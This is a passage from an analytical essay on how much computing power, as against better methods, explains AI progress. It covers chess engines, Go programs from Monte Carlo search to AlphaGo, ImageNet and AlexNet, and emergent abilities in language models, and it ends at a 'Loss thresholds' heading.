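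For the rematch, Hsu's team put as much chess knowledge as they could onto the chip and made its weights adjustable so they could correct the machine's play between games. More software work could have made the system two to four times faster, but they spent the time on chess knowledge instead. Money for hardware was not the limit either. Hsu wrote that anyone willing to pay could have built a machine over a hundred times faster from the same chips. Deep Blue's builders thought they had more to gain from adding knowledge than from adding speed, although the machine is often used as the standard example of victory by brute force.

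### Sixty years of programs in one regression

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, tried to measure the contribution of compute over the whole history. Their chess programs run from Alex Bernstein's of 1957, which played on an IBM 704, to Komodo 13.1 of 2019. Ratings up to 2006 come from games against people, and later ones from the computer championship, where programs play each other. Thompson and colleagues measured compute as positions examined per second, which ignores differences in how much work a program does on each position. For the 31 programs with both figures, they fitted

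Elo = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(compute).

Each tenfold increase in compute goes with a gain of 242 Elo, and the fitted line accounts for 88% of the variation in ratings (R² = 0.88). Compute grew by 38% a year over the period, or 0.14 orders of magnitude, which corresponds to 34 Elo a year. The programs gained 37.6 Elo a year, so by this estimate faster machines account for nine-tenths of the progress, and better programs for less than 4 Elo a year.

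That attribution is much weaker than it looks, because strength, speed and programming skill all rose with the calendar. Suppose speed had no effect on strength at all, and programs gained 37.6 Elo a year only because programmers improved. The machines would still have become faster by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. If they had done so at a perfectly steady rate, a plot of strength against speed would slope upward at 37.6/0.14, or 269 Elo per tenfold rise. In the data the year accounts for 88% of the variation in speed, and the remaining scatter would flatten the slope by the same fraction, to about 236. The study found 242. Repeating the earlier sum with 236 would attribute 33 of the 37.6 Elo a year to a cause that, by assumption, did nothing. (The closeness of the match is partly luck, since the two regressions use somewhat different sets of programs.)

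Ken Thompson's tests on Belle showed that speed affects strength, but a regression without a term for time cannot show how large the effect is.

A common remedy is to test whether ratings rose more when compute rose more, instead of comparing their levels. Thompson and colleagues do this in an appendix and estimate that ten times the compute adds 93 Elo in chess, with a standard error of 55. This is far below 242 and is not significant at the usual 5% level, although their text describes the relationship as significant in every field. I don't put much weight on the lower figure either, because the typical error in this regression is 1,767 Elo, most of the distance between a beginner and a world champion.

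Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim mainly on other evidence, namely experiments in which practitioners got better results by running the same program for longer, and the large sums that people paid for bigger machines. They admit that the spending evidence is weaker for chess after 1997, because the cost of the machines peaked with Deep Blue and then fell.

They ran the same analysis on Go and on three fields with more economic value.

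| Field | Measure | Effect of ten times the compute | R-squared | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather (US forecasts) | Error in temperature three days ahead | 0.33°F smaller | 0.94 | 22 |
| Protein folding | Similarity to the real structure, 0 to 100 | 6.7 points higher | 0.87 | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of exploratory offshore wells that succeed | 43 percentage points higher | 0.85 | 33 |

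Weather is the most convincing of the three. Forecasters solve known physical equations on a grid, and doubling the resolution takes about eight times the computation, so it is clear why more computation would help. The three-day result also holds in the comparison of changes, with a smaller effect of 0.21°F, but the results for four to seven days do not.

The protein result rests on five data points, because only five of around 200 papers reported enough to estimate their compute. Two of the five are DeepMind's AlphaFold systems, which used new methods as well as more compute. In a cleaner test, described in an appendix, researchers ran one folding program, Rosetta, with increasing amounts of compute. The text reports gains of 3% to 8% for each tenfold increase in compute, but the coefficients in the accompanying table amount to less than one point on the hundred-point scale. If the table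 is right, most of the 6.7 points came from better methods.

The oil figure depends on a correction for the exhaustion of easy sites, which by itself lowers BP's success rate by 14 percentage points a year. BP's compute grew 200,000-fold in about two decades. At 43 points per tenfold rise, that should have added about 230 percentage points to a rate that cannot exceed 100%. The estimate makes sense only if two very large trends offset each other, and an error in either would change it a great deal.

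### Old programs on new machines, and new programs on old ones

Grace's estimate of hardware's contribution to chess is lower. She found that programs had gained about 50 Elo a year over four decades and that hardware was responsible for roughly half of this, though she called the estimates of its share very noisy. Some of her evidence comes from comparing programs on equal hardware, where Rybka 4.1 was about 200 Elo stronger than Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006.

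She also describes a case in which the effects of better hardware and better software are easy to confuse. On the Swedish rating list, almost all the progress between 2007 and 2012 came in one jump at the end of 2008, when the list's organisers moved some programs to a much faster computer. The computer was only part of the cause, because two other lists jumped at about the same time without a change of hardware, when a new version of Rybka took the lead. The faster computer raised the average program's rating by 120 points, and the new program accounted for the rest.

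In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for an experiment to separate three causes of progress in chess engines (chess programs): better software, bigger computers, and software that is better only because it suits bigger computers. He proposed finding how little compute a new engine needs to beat an old one on the old machine, and how much an old engine needs to beat a new one on the new machine. The first figure measures improvement at the task the old programmers faced, while the second also includes adaptation to faster hardware.

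Most of the measurements come from one experimenter, Hippke, who used Stockfish, an open-source engine that has been among the strongest for years. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021), he played Stockfish 8, the 2016 version, against copies of itself with half as much thinking time, and repeated the halving down to very low speeds. His results show the following gains for each sixteenfold step.

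| Positions examined per move | Elo of Stockfish 8 | Elo per tenfold rise in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,300 | 1,903 to 2,802 | 747 |
| 68,300 to 1.09 million | 2,802 to 3,205 | 335 |
| 1.09 million to 17.5 million | 3,205 to 3,302 | 81 |

A single program therefore gains much less from extra compute as its compute grows. The 242 Elo in the historical regression is an average over many programs, and running today's program on a faster machine would add much less. Some of the flattening may come from the rating scale, because two nearly perfect players would draw almost every game. The flattening also depends on the engine. Houdini 3, a rival from 2013, flattened at a higher speed than Stockfish did.

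In the same table, Stockfish 8 comes close to Kasparov's rating while examining about 70,000 positions a move. Deep Blue examined 40 billion, more than half a million times as many. The two machines may count positions differently, and a rating earned against programs may not match one earned against grandmasters, but the ratio is large enough to allow for large errors of both kinds.

It is less certain how old a computer could have beaten Kasparov with modern software. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) estimated that it would need 68 MIPS, about the speed of a 100-megahertz Intel 486 from 1994. Hippke simulated the slow machine on a fast one, and later acknowledged that the test gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of in 1994. Machines of that kind typically had 4 to 8 megabytes, according to a user in the forum thread *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium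 75mhz !*. Hippke's 2021 rerun used measured speeds of real processors and moved the date to 1997, about ten years before ordinary PC programs reached Kasparov's level on then-current hardware. That date is also approximate. In another thread, *[Oldies] What's the speed of a recent SF on a 80486-33 MHz ?*, a user rated Stockfish 7 at 2,500 to 2,600 with 180,000 positions a move, while Hippke's figures would put Stockfish 8 at about 3,000.

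Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, tried the opposite experiment by running an old engine on a modern computer. He matched Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, against a then-current version of Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so he could not calculate how far behind it was. He then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021, and found that the older version needed 32 times the compute to play equally well. Good desktop processors had become only about eight times faster in those eight years, so hardware had provided about three doublings and software the equivalent of five.

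The eightfold speed-up raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 Elo points. The gap between the versions was 379 points on an independent rating list and 631 in games between Stockfish versions, a method that exaggerates differences. Hardware thus accounts for 30% to 50% of the improvement, and software for the rest. Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less, but expected the result to hold for longer ones.

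### Why the answer depends on the target

These shares depend on the level of play being measured. Christiano used Hippke's data to compare Stockfish 8 with Fritz, the program that won the computer world championship in 1995. Modern software could have won that title with about a fiftieth of the compute, while modern hardware would have made the necessary compute well over a thousand times cheaper. Hardware therefore contributed more to making 1995 strength easy to reach. Software contributed more to reaching 2015 strength, because the old programs gain so little from further speed on fast hardware that no affordable computer would bring them to that level.

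A forecaster usually wants to know when machines will do something they cannot do yet, which resembles the second comparison. For that purpose, the experiments suggest that a forecast based on hardware growth alone, with the program held fixed, would have been much too low. Moravec's rule could still work as a rule of thumb in chess because programmers kept replacing their programs before the gains from speed ran out, but it then describes the combined effect of faster hardware and better programs.

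The two causes also reinforce each other. Hippke found that the advantage of modern software shrinks on very slow machines, where no program can search far. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that evaluates positions with a neural network, needed about twice the compute of Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 Elo on old processors, though it can beat conventional engines on suitable modern ones. Developers test each change to Stockfish in thousands of quick games, more than anyone could have run on the computers of 1990. Since version 12, Stockfish has also used a neural network, which takes compute to train before it plays any games. Part of the gain that Hippke attributes to software therefore came from computing power that his measure leaves out.

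### Steady progress, and its limits as a lesson

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from human beginner level to superhuman strength. Progress was steady over those decades, and the usual causes of a plateau were mostly absent. Hardware kept improving, first through supercomputers and special-purpose chips and later through cheap desktop processors. Programmers found new methods of search and evaluation while the old ones were still producing gains. Elo ratings also have no fixed maximum, since a stronger program can always gain points by beating the previous champion.

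Chess had one short plateau. After the jump of 2008, Grace found no clear progress at the top of the rating lists up to 2013. Those lists ran programs on standard machines, so a pause in hardware growth could not have caused the plateau. The cause was either the programming methods or the ratings themselves, and at least one list was changing its rating methods at the time. Stockfish's later gains show that chess programming had not reached its limit.

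One reply to Christiano's proposal was that chess is a poor guide to AI in general. According to the reply, people study chess because it has a long record of consistent progress, but progress on any problem with a record that long must have been slow. Fields in which a single discovery took computers from failure to success would not show such steady progress, and are less likely to attract this kind of study.

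Chess is also unusual in having exact rules. A program can generate every legal move and recognise checkmate, so even a crude evaluation function becomes more useful as the search gets deeper. Weather forecasting partly shares this advantage, because the equations of the atmosphere serve as its rules. Face recognition and translation have no list of legal moves to search and no final position that shows whether the program was right. Extra speed helps with these tasks only once the program has a good way of judging its answers, which programmers had great trouble writing by hand.

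## Go and image recognition before and after neural networks on graphics processors

Go's rules are as exact as those of chess, but for decades nobody could write a program that was good at judging who was winning. In both Go and image recognition, progress slowed or stopped while processors kept getting faster, then picked up again when researchers trained neural networks on graphics processors (GPUs).

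### Why faster processors did little for Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu, a beginner, to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Professionals have their own dan ranks. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, about one for each grade of difference, so the handicap a program needs against a professional roughly measures how much weaker the program is.

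*Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) gives roughly 40 possible moves per turn in chess and more than 250 in Go. Alpha-beta pruning at best doubles the depth a program can search with the same computation, so each extra ply then multiplies the computation by about √40, or 6, in chess and √250, or 16, in Go. If processors double in speed every two years, they become eight times faster in six years. With perfect pruning, that allows 1.1 extra plies in chess and 0.75 in Go.

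An extra three-quarters of a ply would still have helped a program that could evaluate the positions it reached. A chess program can get a usable estimate by adding up the values of the pieces. In Go, a single stone is worth little, and the value of a group depends on whether the opponent will eventually capture it, which may not be clear until much later in the game. Schaeffer and colleagues considered this a bigger problem than the number of possible moves. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, extra processor power had little effect on Go programs from about 2000 to 2006, while chess programs used it to search deeper. Since hardware was still improving during those years, the method used by Go programs had reached its limit.

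Go programs had improved in the 1990s, when programmers added knowledge of the game by hand. Grace looked at the Ing challenges, which offered prizes for beating strong young players at smaller and smaller handicaps, and found gains of slightly less than a stone a year. The gains were uneven, with the record handicap falling from 17 stones to 13 in one year and staying the same in three others. At the end of 1997 HandTalk, then the leading program, won two of three games against Taiwanese trainee professionals who gave it 11 stones, a result that puts it at about 6 kyu.

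Results like these overstated the programs' strength. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, a 5-kyu amateur, gave HandTalk 20 stones and beat it, although he played the commercial version, which may have been weaker. Computer-go.info attributes his win mainly to the many games he had played to learn the program's mistakes.

### Monte Carlo tree search

The method that ended this stall does without an evaluation function. To judge a position, the program plays random legal moves for both sides until the game is over and records who won, then repeats this thousands of times. If random games after move A end in a win 73% of the time and those after move B only 54%, move A is probably better. Monte Carlo tree search uses these results to decide which lines to examine further. Schaeffer and colleagues describe four steps, which the program repeats until it runs out of time or memory:

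1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the tree of moves it has already examined down to a position at its edge.
2. From there it plays random moves to the end of the game.
3. It adds the win or loss to the statistics of every position on the path, and discards the random moves.
4. It adds one new position to the tree.

In the first step the program has to choose between moves that have done well so far and moves it has hardly tried. UCT, a rule from 2006, picks the move with the highest value of

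w/n + c√(ln N / n),

where w is the number of wins in the n games played through that move, N is the number played through the position before it, and c is a constant. Suppose a position has had 100 games. Move A won 36 of 60 and move B won 2 of 5. With c = 1, A scores 0.60 + 0.28 = 0.88 and B scores 0.40 + 0.96 = 1.36, so the program tries B next. If B keeps losing, its second term shrinks and the program returns to A. At the end it usually plays the move with the most wins, because 65,000 wins in 100,000 games are better evidence than 7 in 10.

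Programs could now use extra computing power. The error in an estimated win rate shrinks with the square root of the number of games, from about 5 percentage points after 100 games to 0.5 after 10,000, and different processors can play different games at the same time. Grace cites tests in which each doubling of computation added around 100 Elo to a Go program, though the gain shrank with further doublings. Clusters of separate computers gained less than single machines with shared memory.

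Most of the following results come from computer-go.info, which records matches between people and leading programs. The TPUs in the last two rows are Google's chips for neural networks.

| Date | Program | Opponent | Handicap | Result for the program | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, 8 dan | 9 stones | Won | 800 processors |
| August 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi, 6 dan | 5 stones | Won | 26 cores |
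| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | 4 stones | Won | 22 cores |
| March 2015 | DolBaram | Chikun Cho, 9 dan | 4 stones | Won | Not given |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, 2 dan | None | Won 5–0 | 1,202 processors, 176 GPUs |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol, 9 dan | None | Won 4–1 | 48 TPUs |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo | Ke Jie, 9 dan | None | Won 3–0 | 4 TPUs |

Hardware explains little of the rise from 2008 to 2012. MoGo played Kim on a borrowed European supercomputer that could perform 15 trillion floating-point operations a second, according to the American Go E-Journal (2008). Less than four years later, Zen played with five fewer handicap stones on four linked PCs that had about a thirty-sixth as many cores. One of MoGo's programmers had said that doubling its computation gave it a 63% chance of beating the previous version. Hearn, in *How long until a computer beats a pro*,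 treated this gain as half a stone, which means that one stone requires four times the compute. At that rate, MoGo would have needed about 1,000 (4⁵) times the compute to play with five fewer stones. These are single games against different professionals, and the true factor could be several times larger or smaller, but better programming clearly contributed most of the gain.

Progress then slowed from 2012 to 2015. The best programs still needed a four-stone handicap against top professionals in 2015, and Crazy Stone lost to Cho with three stones. That November, DolBaram lost to Lian Xiao, a 7-dan professional, with four and five stones, and won only with six. The programmers' compute had also grown little, since Zen was still running on 20 cores in February 2016. They would have needed 256 times as much compute to gain four stones at Hearn's rate. Progress therefore slowed both because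 random games were producing smaller gains and because hobbyists and university groups were not buying larger machines.

### AlphaGo and its successors

AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, kept the tree search and added two neural networks. The policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability, and the value network estimates who will win. DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict the moves of strong players in recorded games from an internet server. It then had the network play against versions of itself, and used positions from such games to train the value network. During a game, the program mostly searches moves to which the policy network gives a high probability. It evaluates new positions by combining the value network's estimate with the result of a fast simulated game.

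The neural-network method depended on GPUs. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reported that the policy network took 3 milliseconds to choose a move, compared with 2 microseconds for the simple rule used in simulated games. Training the policy network to predict human moves took three weeks on 50 GPUs. Without any search, the networks played about as well as programs that simulated thousands of games for each move.

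AlphaGo's strength varied greatly with the number of GPUs it used. Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, pointed out that the version on one GPU was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. In DeepMind's tests, with two seconds a move, AlphaGo rated 2,181 Elo on one GPU, 2,890 on eight and 3,168 on 280. The gain per tenfold increase in GPUs was about 785 Elo between one and eight GPUs, but only 180 between eight and 280. Stockfish's gains in chess shrank in much the same way. Brundage doubted that the same system could have become superhuman ten or twenty years earlier.

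He also argued that comparisons with earlier programs exaggerated the advance in methods. Fifteen to twenty people worked on AlphaGo, compared with one or two for most programs, and it used far more hardware than any other Go program had. The fairest comparison would have been to run Crazy Stone or Zen on a machine as large as AlphaGo's. In October 2015 AlphaGo had about 55 times as many conventional processors as Zen had cores in 2012. If each fourfold increase adds one stone, Zen would have gained slightly less than three stones from that much hardware, and probably fewer because clusters scale poorly. Zen would still have been about a stone short of the top professionals, so I think the larger machine explains much of the jump but not all.

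Zen's progress supports this division. In January 2016, a version that reportedly included neural networks briefly reached 7 dan on an internet server. In February, Zen still received a four-stone handicap against an 8-dan professional, but in July it beat Cho Hye-Yeon, 9 dan, with a two-stone handicap. Later that year, it won one of three games against Chikun Cho without a handicap, running on a server with 44 cores and four GPUs. A larger machine accounts for some of that gain, but the server had only a small fraction of AlphaGo's hardware.

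Later systems needed less hardware to play. The version that beat Ke Jie used a twelfth as many TPUs as the one that beat Lee Sedol. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates superhuman play to 2017, because in October of that year a new version, AlphaGo Zero, won 89 of 100 games against the program that had beaten Ke Jie. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing millions of games against itself, without any human games. Training these later systems still took a great deal of computing power, but that amount also fell. In 2019 David Wu, who wrote the program KataGo, reported that it needed a fiftieth of the compute of comparable systems.

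### The regression for Go

Across 104 Go programs, Thompson and colleagues found that ten times the compute was associated with a gain of 246 Elo, almost the same as the 242 they found in chess. The similarity means little, because they rated the Go programs by converting the ranks and handicaps of human opponents into points, which may not be equivalent to chess points.

The paper's figures for computing power are inconsistent. One passage gives a hundred-billion-fold increase for Go programs since 1990, with computing power doubling every year. That increase would take between 36 and 37 doublings, but fewer than 33 years passed between 1990 and the paper's publication in 2022. A later passage gives a 390-million-fold increase, which is much more plausible because it would take just under 30 years at the paper's fitted growth rate of 94.9%, or 0.29 orders of magnitude, a year. But the same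 passage gives only a 140-fold increase for chess, after an earlier statement that it was 100-million-fold, so the fitted rate for Go is safer to use than either total.

The fit is also looser than in chess, with compute accounting for 49% of the variation in Go ratings (R² = 0.49) compared with 88% in chess. (The paper gives the same F statistic, 218, for both games, but an R² of 0.49 with 104 programs gives about 98, which is still highly significant.) R² measures how closely the programs follow the line, and the slope measures how much strength rises with compute, so a low R² doesn't mean that compute has little effect. A typical Go program lies about 396 Elo from the line, equivalent to a fortyfold change in compute. In chess the typical distance is 180 Elo, equivalent to a less than sixfold change.

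Some of this scatter comes from differences in method. Zen in 2012 ran on a much smaller machine than MoGo in 2008 but was much stronger, so no single line can fit both. The rest is measurement error. Many ratings depend on one or two handicap games, and the hardware at public events ranged from laptops with two cores to AlphaGo's cluster.

Forecasters care about the error in years. At the study's growth rates, compute takes five and a half years to grow fortyfold in Go and slightly more than five years to grow 5.6-fold in chess, so the line predicts dates about equally badly in both games.

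As in chess, improvements over time that have nothing to do with compute could produce most of the slope. The year accounts for 74% of the variation in compute, so even if the whole average gain of 84 Elo a year came from better programming, the regression would still give a slope of about 84/0.29 × 0.74, or 214 Elo per tenfold increase in compute. The measured slope is 246, with a standard error of 24. The tests on individual programs are much better evidence that compute makes Go programs stronger.

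### ImageNet and AlexNet

ImageNet is a large database of labelled photographs, released in 2009. In its annual competition, which began in 2010, programs sorted pictures into 1,000 categories. Each program could give five labels per picture, and its answer counted as an error if none was right.

| Year | Lowest error | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | Hand-designed image features |
| 2011 | 25.8% | Hand-designed image features |
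| 2012 | 15.3% | AlexNet |
| 2013 | 11.7% | Neural network |
| 2014 | 6.7% | GoogLeNet, 22 layers |
| 2015 | 3.6% | ResNet, 152 layers |

A careful human annotator had an error rate of 5.1%, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. In 2012 the best entry apart from AlexNet had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so the older methods had stopped improving. Another competition, PASCAL VOC, ran new programs on old sets of pictures so that results from different years could be compared. Grace found that programs improved slowly in 2011 at locating objects in those pictures, and got worse on some kinds of object. She also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who wrote in 2012 that vision programs tended to reach a plateau well below human ability and then improve extremely slowly. He allowed for exceptions,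 and mentioned a startling recent success by Geoffrey Hinton.

Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever built AlexNet at the University of Toronto. It is a convolutional network, a type that researchers had used since the 1980s to read handwritten digits. It slides small filters across the picture, and each filter responds to the same pattern wherever it appears. Later layers combine edges into textures, then parts, then whole objects. The network learns its filters from labelled examples, so nobody has to design them.

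The new network was much larger than its predecessors, with 60 million parameters. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained it on 1.2 million pictures in five to six days, using two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012). Each card had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network and the intermediate results stored during training, so the researchers put half of the filters on each card and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. The two-card network's error was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a one-card network with half as many filters.

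"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", the 2012 paper that introduced AlexNet, said the network's size was limited mainly by GPU memory and by how much training time its builders would tolerate. It also predicted that results would improve simply by waiting for faster GPUs and larger datasets. This is rare direct evidence from the builders of a new method that compute and memory limited it.

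They also used better methods. Simpler artificial neurons made training several times faster, and randomly switching off half the neurons in some layers kept the network from memorising its examples. Averaging the predictions of several networks also helped. The 15.3% error comes from seven networks, two of which had also learned from a larger set of pictures. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* uses 16.4%, the error of five networks trained only on the competition's pictures. A single network had an error of 18.2%, still far below that of the older programs.

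### How much of the later progress came from compute

After 2012 the winning networks used more arithmetic, but the amount didn't determine their accuracy. GoogLeNet had a twelfth of AlexNet's parameters and did about twice as much arithmetic per picture, yet its error was less than half as large. ResNet did about 16 times as much arithmetic per picture as AlexNet, but it worked only because its designers found a way to train very deep networks, by letting each layer add a correction to its input. Before that, adding layers could increase the error.

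Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that a network needed 44 times less training compute to match AlexNet's accuracy in 2019 than in 2012, a halving every 16 months. They calculated that over the same years, Moore's law (a doubling of computing power per dollar every two years) would have made the original training run about 11 times cheaper.

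*Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) fitted a formula similar to a language-model scaling law to many ImageNet networks at different levels of accuracy. It estimated that better methods halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months, and that methods and compute had contributed about equally to progress. The 95% confidence interval ran from 4 to 25 months, or a yearly improvement of 1.4 to 8 times, and so includes the 16 months found by Hernandez and Brown. Over seven years, however, halving every nine months reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 640, compared with 44 for Hernandez and Brown's fixed target.

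Both studies start with AlexNet, so neither measures the change from hand-designed features to neural networks. That change is hard to express as a reduction in compute, because nobody showed that the older methods could reach 15% error with any amount of it.

### Dates from flat years and dates from hardware

Several forecasts from the Go community can be compared with the outcome. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* in 1997 that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go. In 2007 Hsu, who had designed Deep Blue's chips, expected brute-force search to produce a champion-level machine within ten years. *Cracking Go*, posted by prostoalex on the discussion site Slashdot, quotes his guess that searching a trillion positions a second would be enough. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated recent progress and got a date four years away. Hearn assumed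 that MoGo's program would stay the same and expected it to take 32 years to gain the eight stones it needed, which would require 16 doublings of compute.

| Forecaster | Made in | Basis | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hut | 1997 | Judgement | 2097 or later |
| Hsu | 2007 | Brute-force search on faster chips | By 2017 |
| Hearn | 2008 | The same program on faster machines | 2040 |
| Yamashita | 2011 | Trend in playing strength | 2015 |

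AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Progress from 2000 to 2006, or during the years when programs stayed at a four-stone handicap, was too slow to extrapolate to a date for such a win. Pessimism based on those slow years was common. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, thought shortly before AlphaGo that beating a top player would take another decade, and Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) says experts had predicted a wait of at least ten years. Brundage objected that nobody had surveyed experts properly. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, a specialist in game-playing programs, had told him that superhuman Go would take five years at most.

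A longer trend would have given a better forecast. HandTalk, at 6 kyu, was 14 grades below a top professional. At 0.9 grades a year, the pace of the Ing challenges, programs would have closed that gap in about 2013. Yamashita's predicted date was also close, although he used data from the years of fast progress just after Monte Carlo tree search was introduced.

A date forecast from hardware alone depends on the method the forecaster assumes. Hearn's date was 24 years too late, partly because he assumed that compute for Go programs would double every two years. It doubled about every year, and with that rate he would have got 2024. Hsu's date was right, but that is poor evidence for his reasoning, because he expected a machine that searched about 5,000 times as fast as Deep Blue, and AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had.

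If ImageNet error had kept falling by as many percentage points each year as it did from 2010 to 2011, it would have reached human level in about 2020, or in 2029 if it had kept falling by the same percentage. Neural networks reached that level in 2015. AlexNet was three to five years ahead of these two trends, which agrees with AI Impacts' conclusion that it was not a jump of more than ten years. But the trends are little more than guesses, because they rest on only two earlier results.

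A hardware forecast could have done better for image recognition if the forecaster had known what to look for. AlexNet does about 1.4 billion operations to classify a picture and roughly three times as many to learn from it, so about 90 passes over 1.2 million pictures take about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations. Moravec said that AI programs had 500 MIPS available in 1998. At that speed, with one operation per instruction, training would have taken almost 29 years. Training in a week requires 7.5 × 10¹¹ operations a second, about 6,300 times the speed that $1,000 bought in 1997, or 12.6 doublings. $1,000 would buy that speed by 2010 if computing power per dollar doubled every year, and by 2018 if it doubled every 20 months. Researchers did the experiment in 2012 with two graphics cards that cost about $1,000 together.

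But nobody in 1997 knew that a network of this size would work, or how many labelled pictures it would need, and those labelled pictures didn't exist until 2009. After 2012, hardware prices also became a poor guide to how much compute researchers used. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* describes the compute of the largest experiments as growing about tenfold a year, while a tenfold fall in the cost of computing took between 4 and 12 years. Most of that growth came from larger budgets, which a forecaster following chip prices would have missed.

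## Abilities that appear suddenly as language models grow

New methods ended the plateaus in Go and image recognition, but language models have gone from failing at particular tasks to succeeding when their builders changed little except scale. Performance on these tasks showed no progress over several orders of magnitude of compute, even though loss fell smoothly. Forecasters could not have told from the loss alone that a new ability was close.

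### Jumps in the models of 2020 to 2022

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such cases from models that are now several generations old. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. The scores of Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at about 10²³ FLOP. On the MMLU exam questions, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better.

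Some of these jumps may look sharper than they were, because there were few models to test. The two largest GPT-3 models had 13 and 175 billion parameters, and the larger took about 13 times as much compute to train. A score that climbed steadily over that range would look like a jump between two neighbouring points.

When a model's scores stay flat, researchers can easily mistake a shortage of compute for the limit of a method, as GPT-3's developers did with the Word in Context test. The test requires a model to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and GPT-3 and Chinchilla both scored at chance. GPT-3's developers suspected the model's architecture or training objective, and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. Google then trained PaLM, a conventional left-to-right model with about eight times GPT-3's compute, and it scored above chance. The jump came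 between PaLM's 62-billion-parameter and 540-billion-parameter versions, which differed mainly in scale.

Other factors besides compute also mattered. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a suite of more than 200 tests, a smaller version of PaLM scored above chance while LaMDA and GPT-3 stayed near it, although PaLM had fewer parameters and used less training compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggest that better data and changes to the architecture helped. The number of FLOP at which an ability appears therefore depends on how the model is trained, and better methods can lower it.

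### How steady gains produce a flat line

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. If a task takes ten steps and a model gets each one right independently with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability p¹⁰.

| Success per step | Loss per step | Success on the whole task | Orders of magnitude of compute above the first row |
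|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.6% | 0.8 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3% | 1.7 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% | 2.9 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% | 4.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% | 6.7 |

The last column assumes that ten times the compute cuts the loss per step by about a third, as it does for the reducible loss on ordinary text (an exponent of 0.17). On a test of 100 such tasks, a model with 50% success per step would have about a 90% chance of getting every task wrong, in which case it would score the same as a model that could do none of the steps.

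The table explains the long flat stretch better than the jump. Going from 11% to 60% takes almost four orders of magnitude of compute, or more than five years of growth at 5× a year. If the loss per step follows a power law with exponent a, the score never rises by more than about 0.85a for each tenfold increase in compute, which is 14 percentage points here. Adding steps delays the rise but doesn't make it steeper when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis. A model can go from failure to success within one tenfold increase only if its errors on that task fall much faster than its errors on text in general.

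Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models, which they asked to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy seemed to jump with model size when the answers had four or five digits, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell smoothly. Testing with more questions showed that even the smallest models were slightly better than chance.

They also found that over 92% of the claimed jumps on BIG-Bench occurred under two all-or-nothing scores, multiple choice and exact match. These are also among the most common ways to score a test, so the figure alone is weak evidence that the scores caused the jumps. It is more persuasive that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value, 1 for the right answer and 0 for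 the others.

Wei and colleagues had noticed part of this a year earlier. On six BIG-Bench tasks, small models' loss on the correct answers improved while their scores stayed flat. But they could not predict from this where the jumps would come, and they pointed out that jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the model doesn't have to get a long answer exactly right.

*Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) extends the explanation to models that choose only among their most likely tokens, and again derives a sudden rise from smooth improvement at each token. However, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that people often care about the all-or-nothing result, and that it isn't clear the graded score predicts it. For example, a program that is 95% correct may still not run.

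### Loss thresholds

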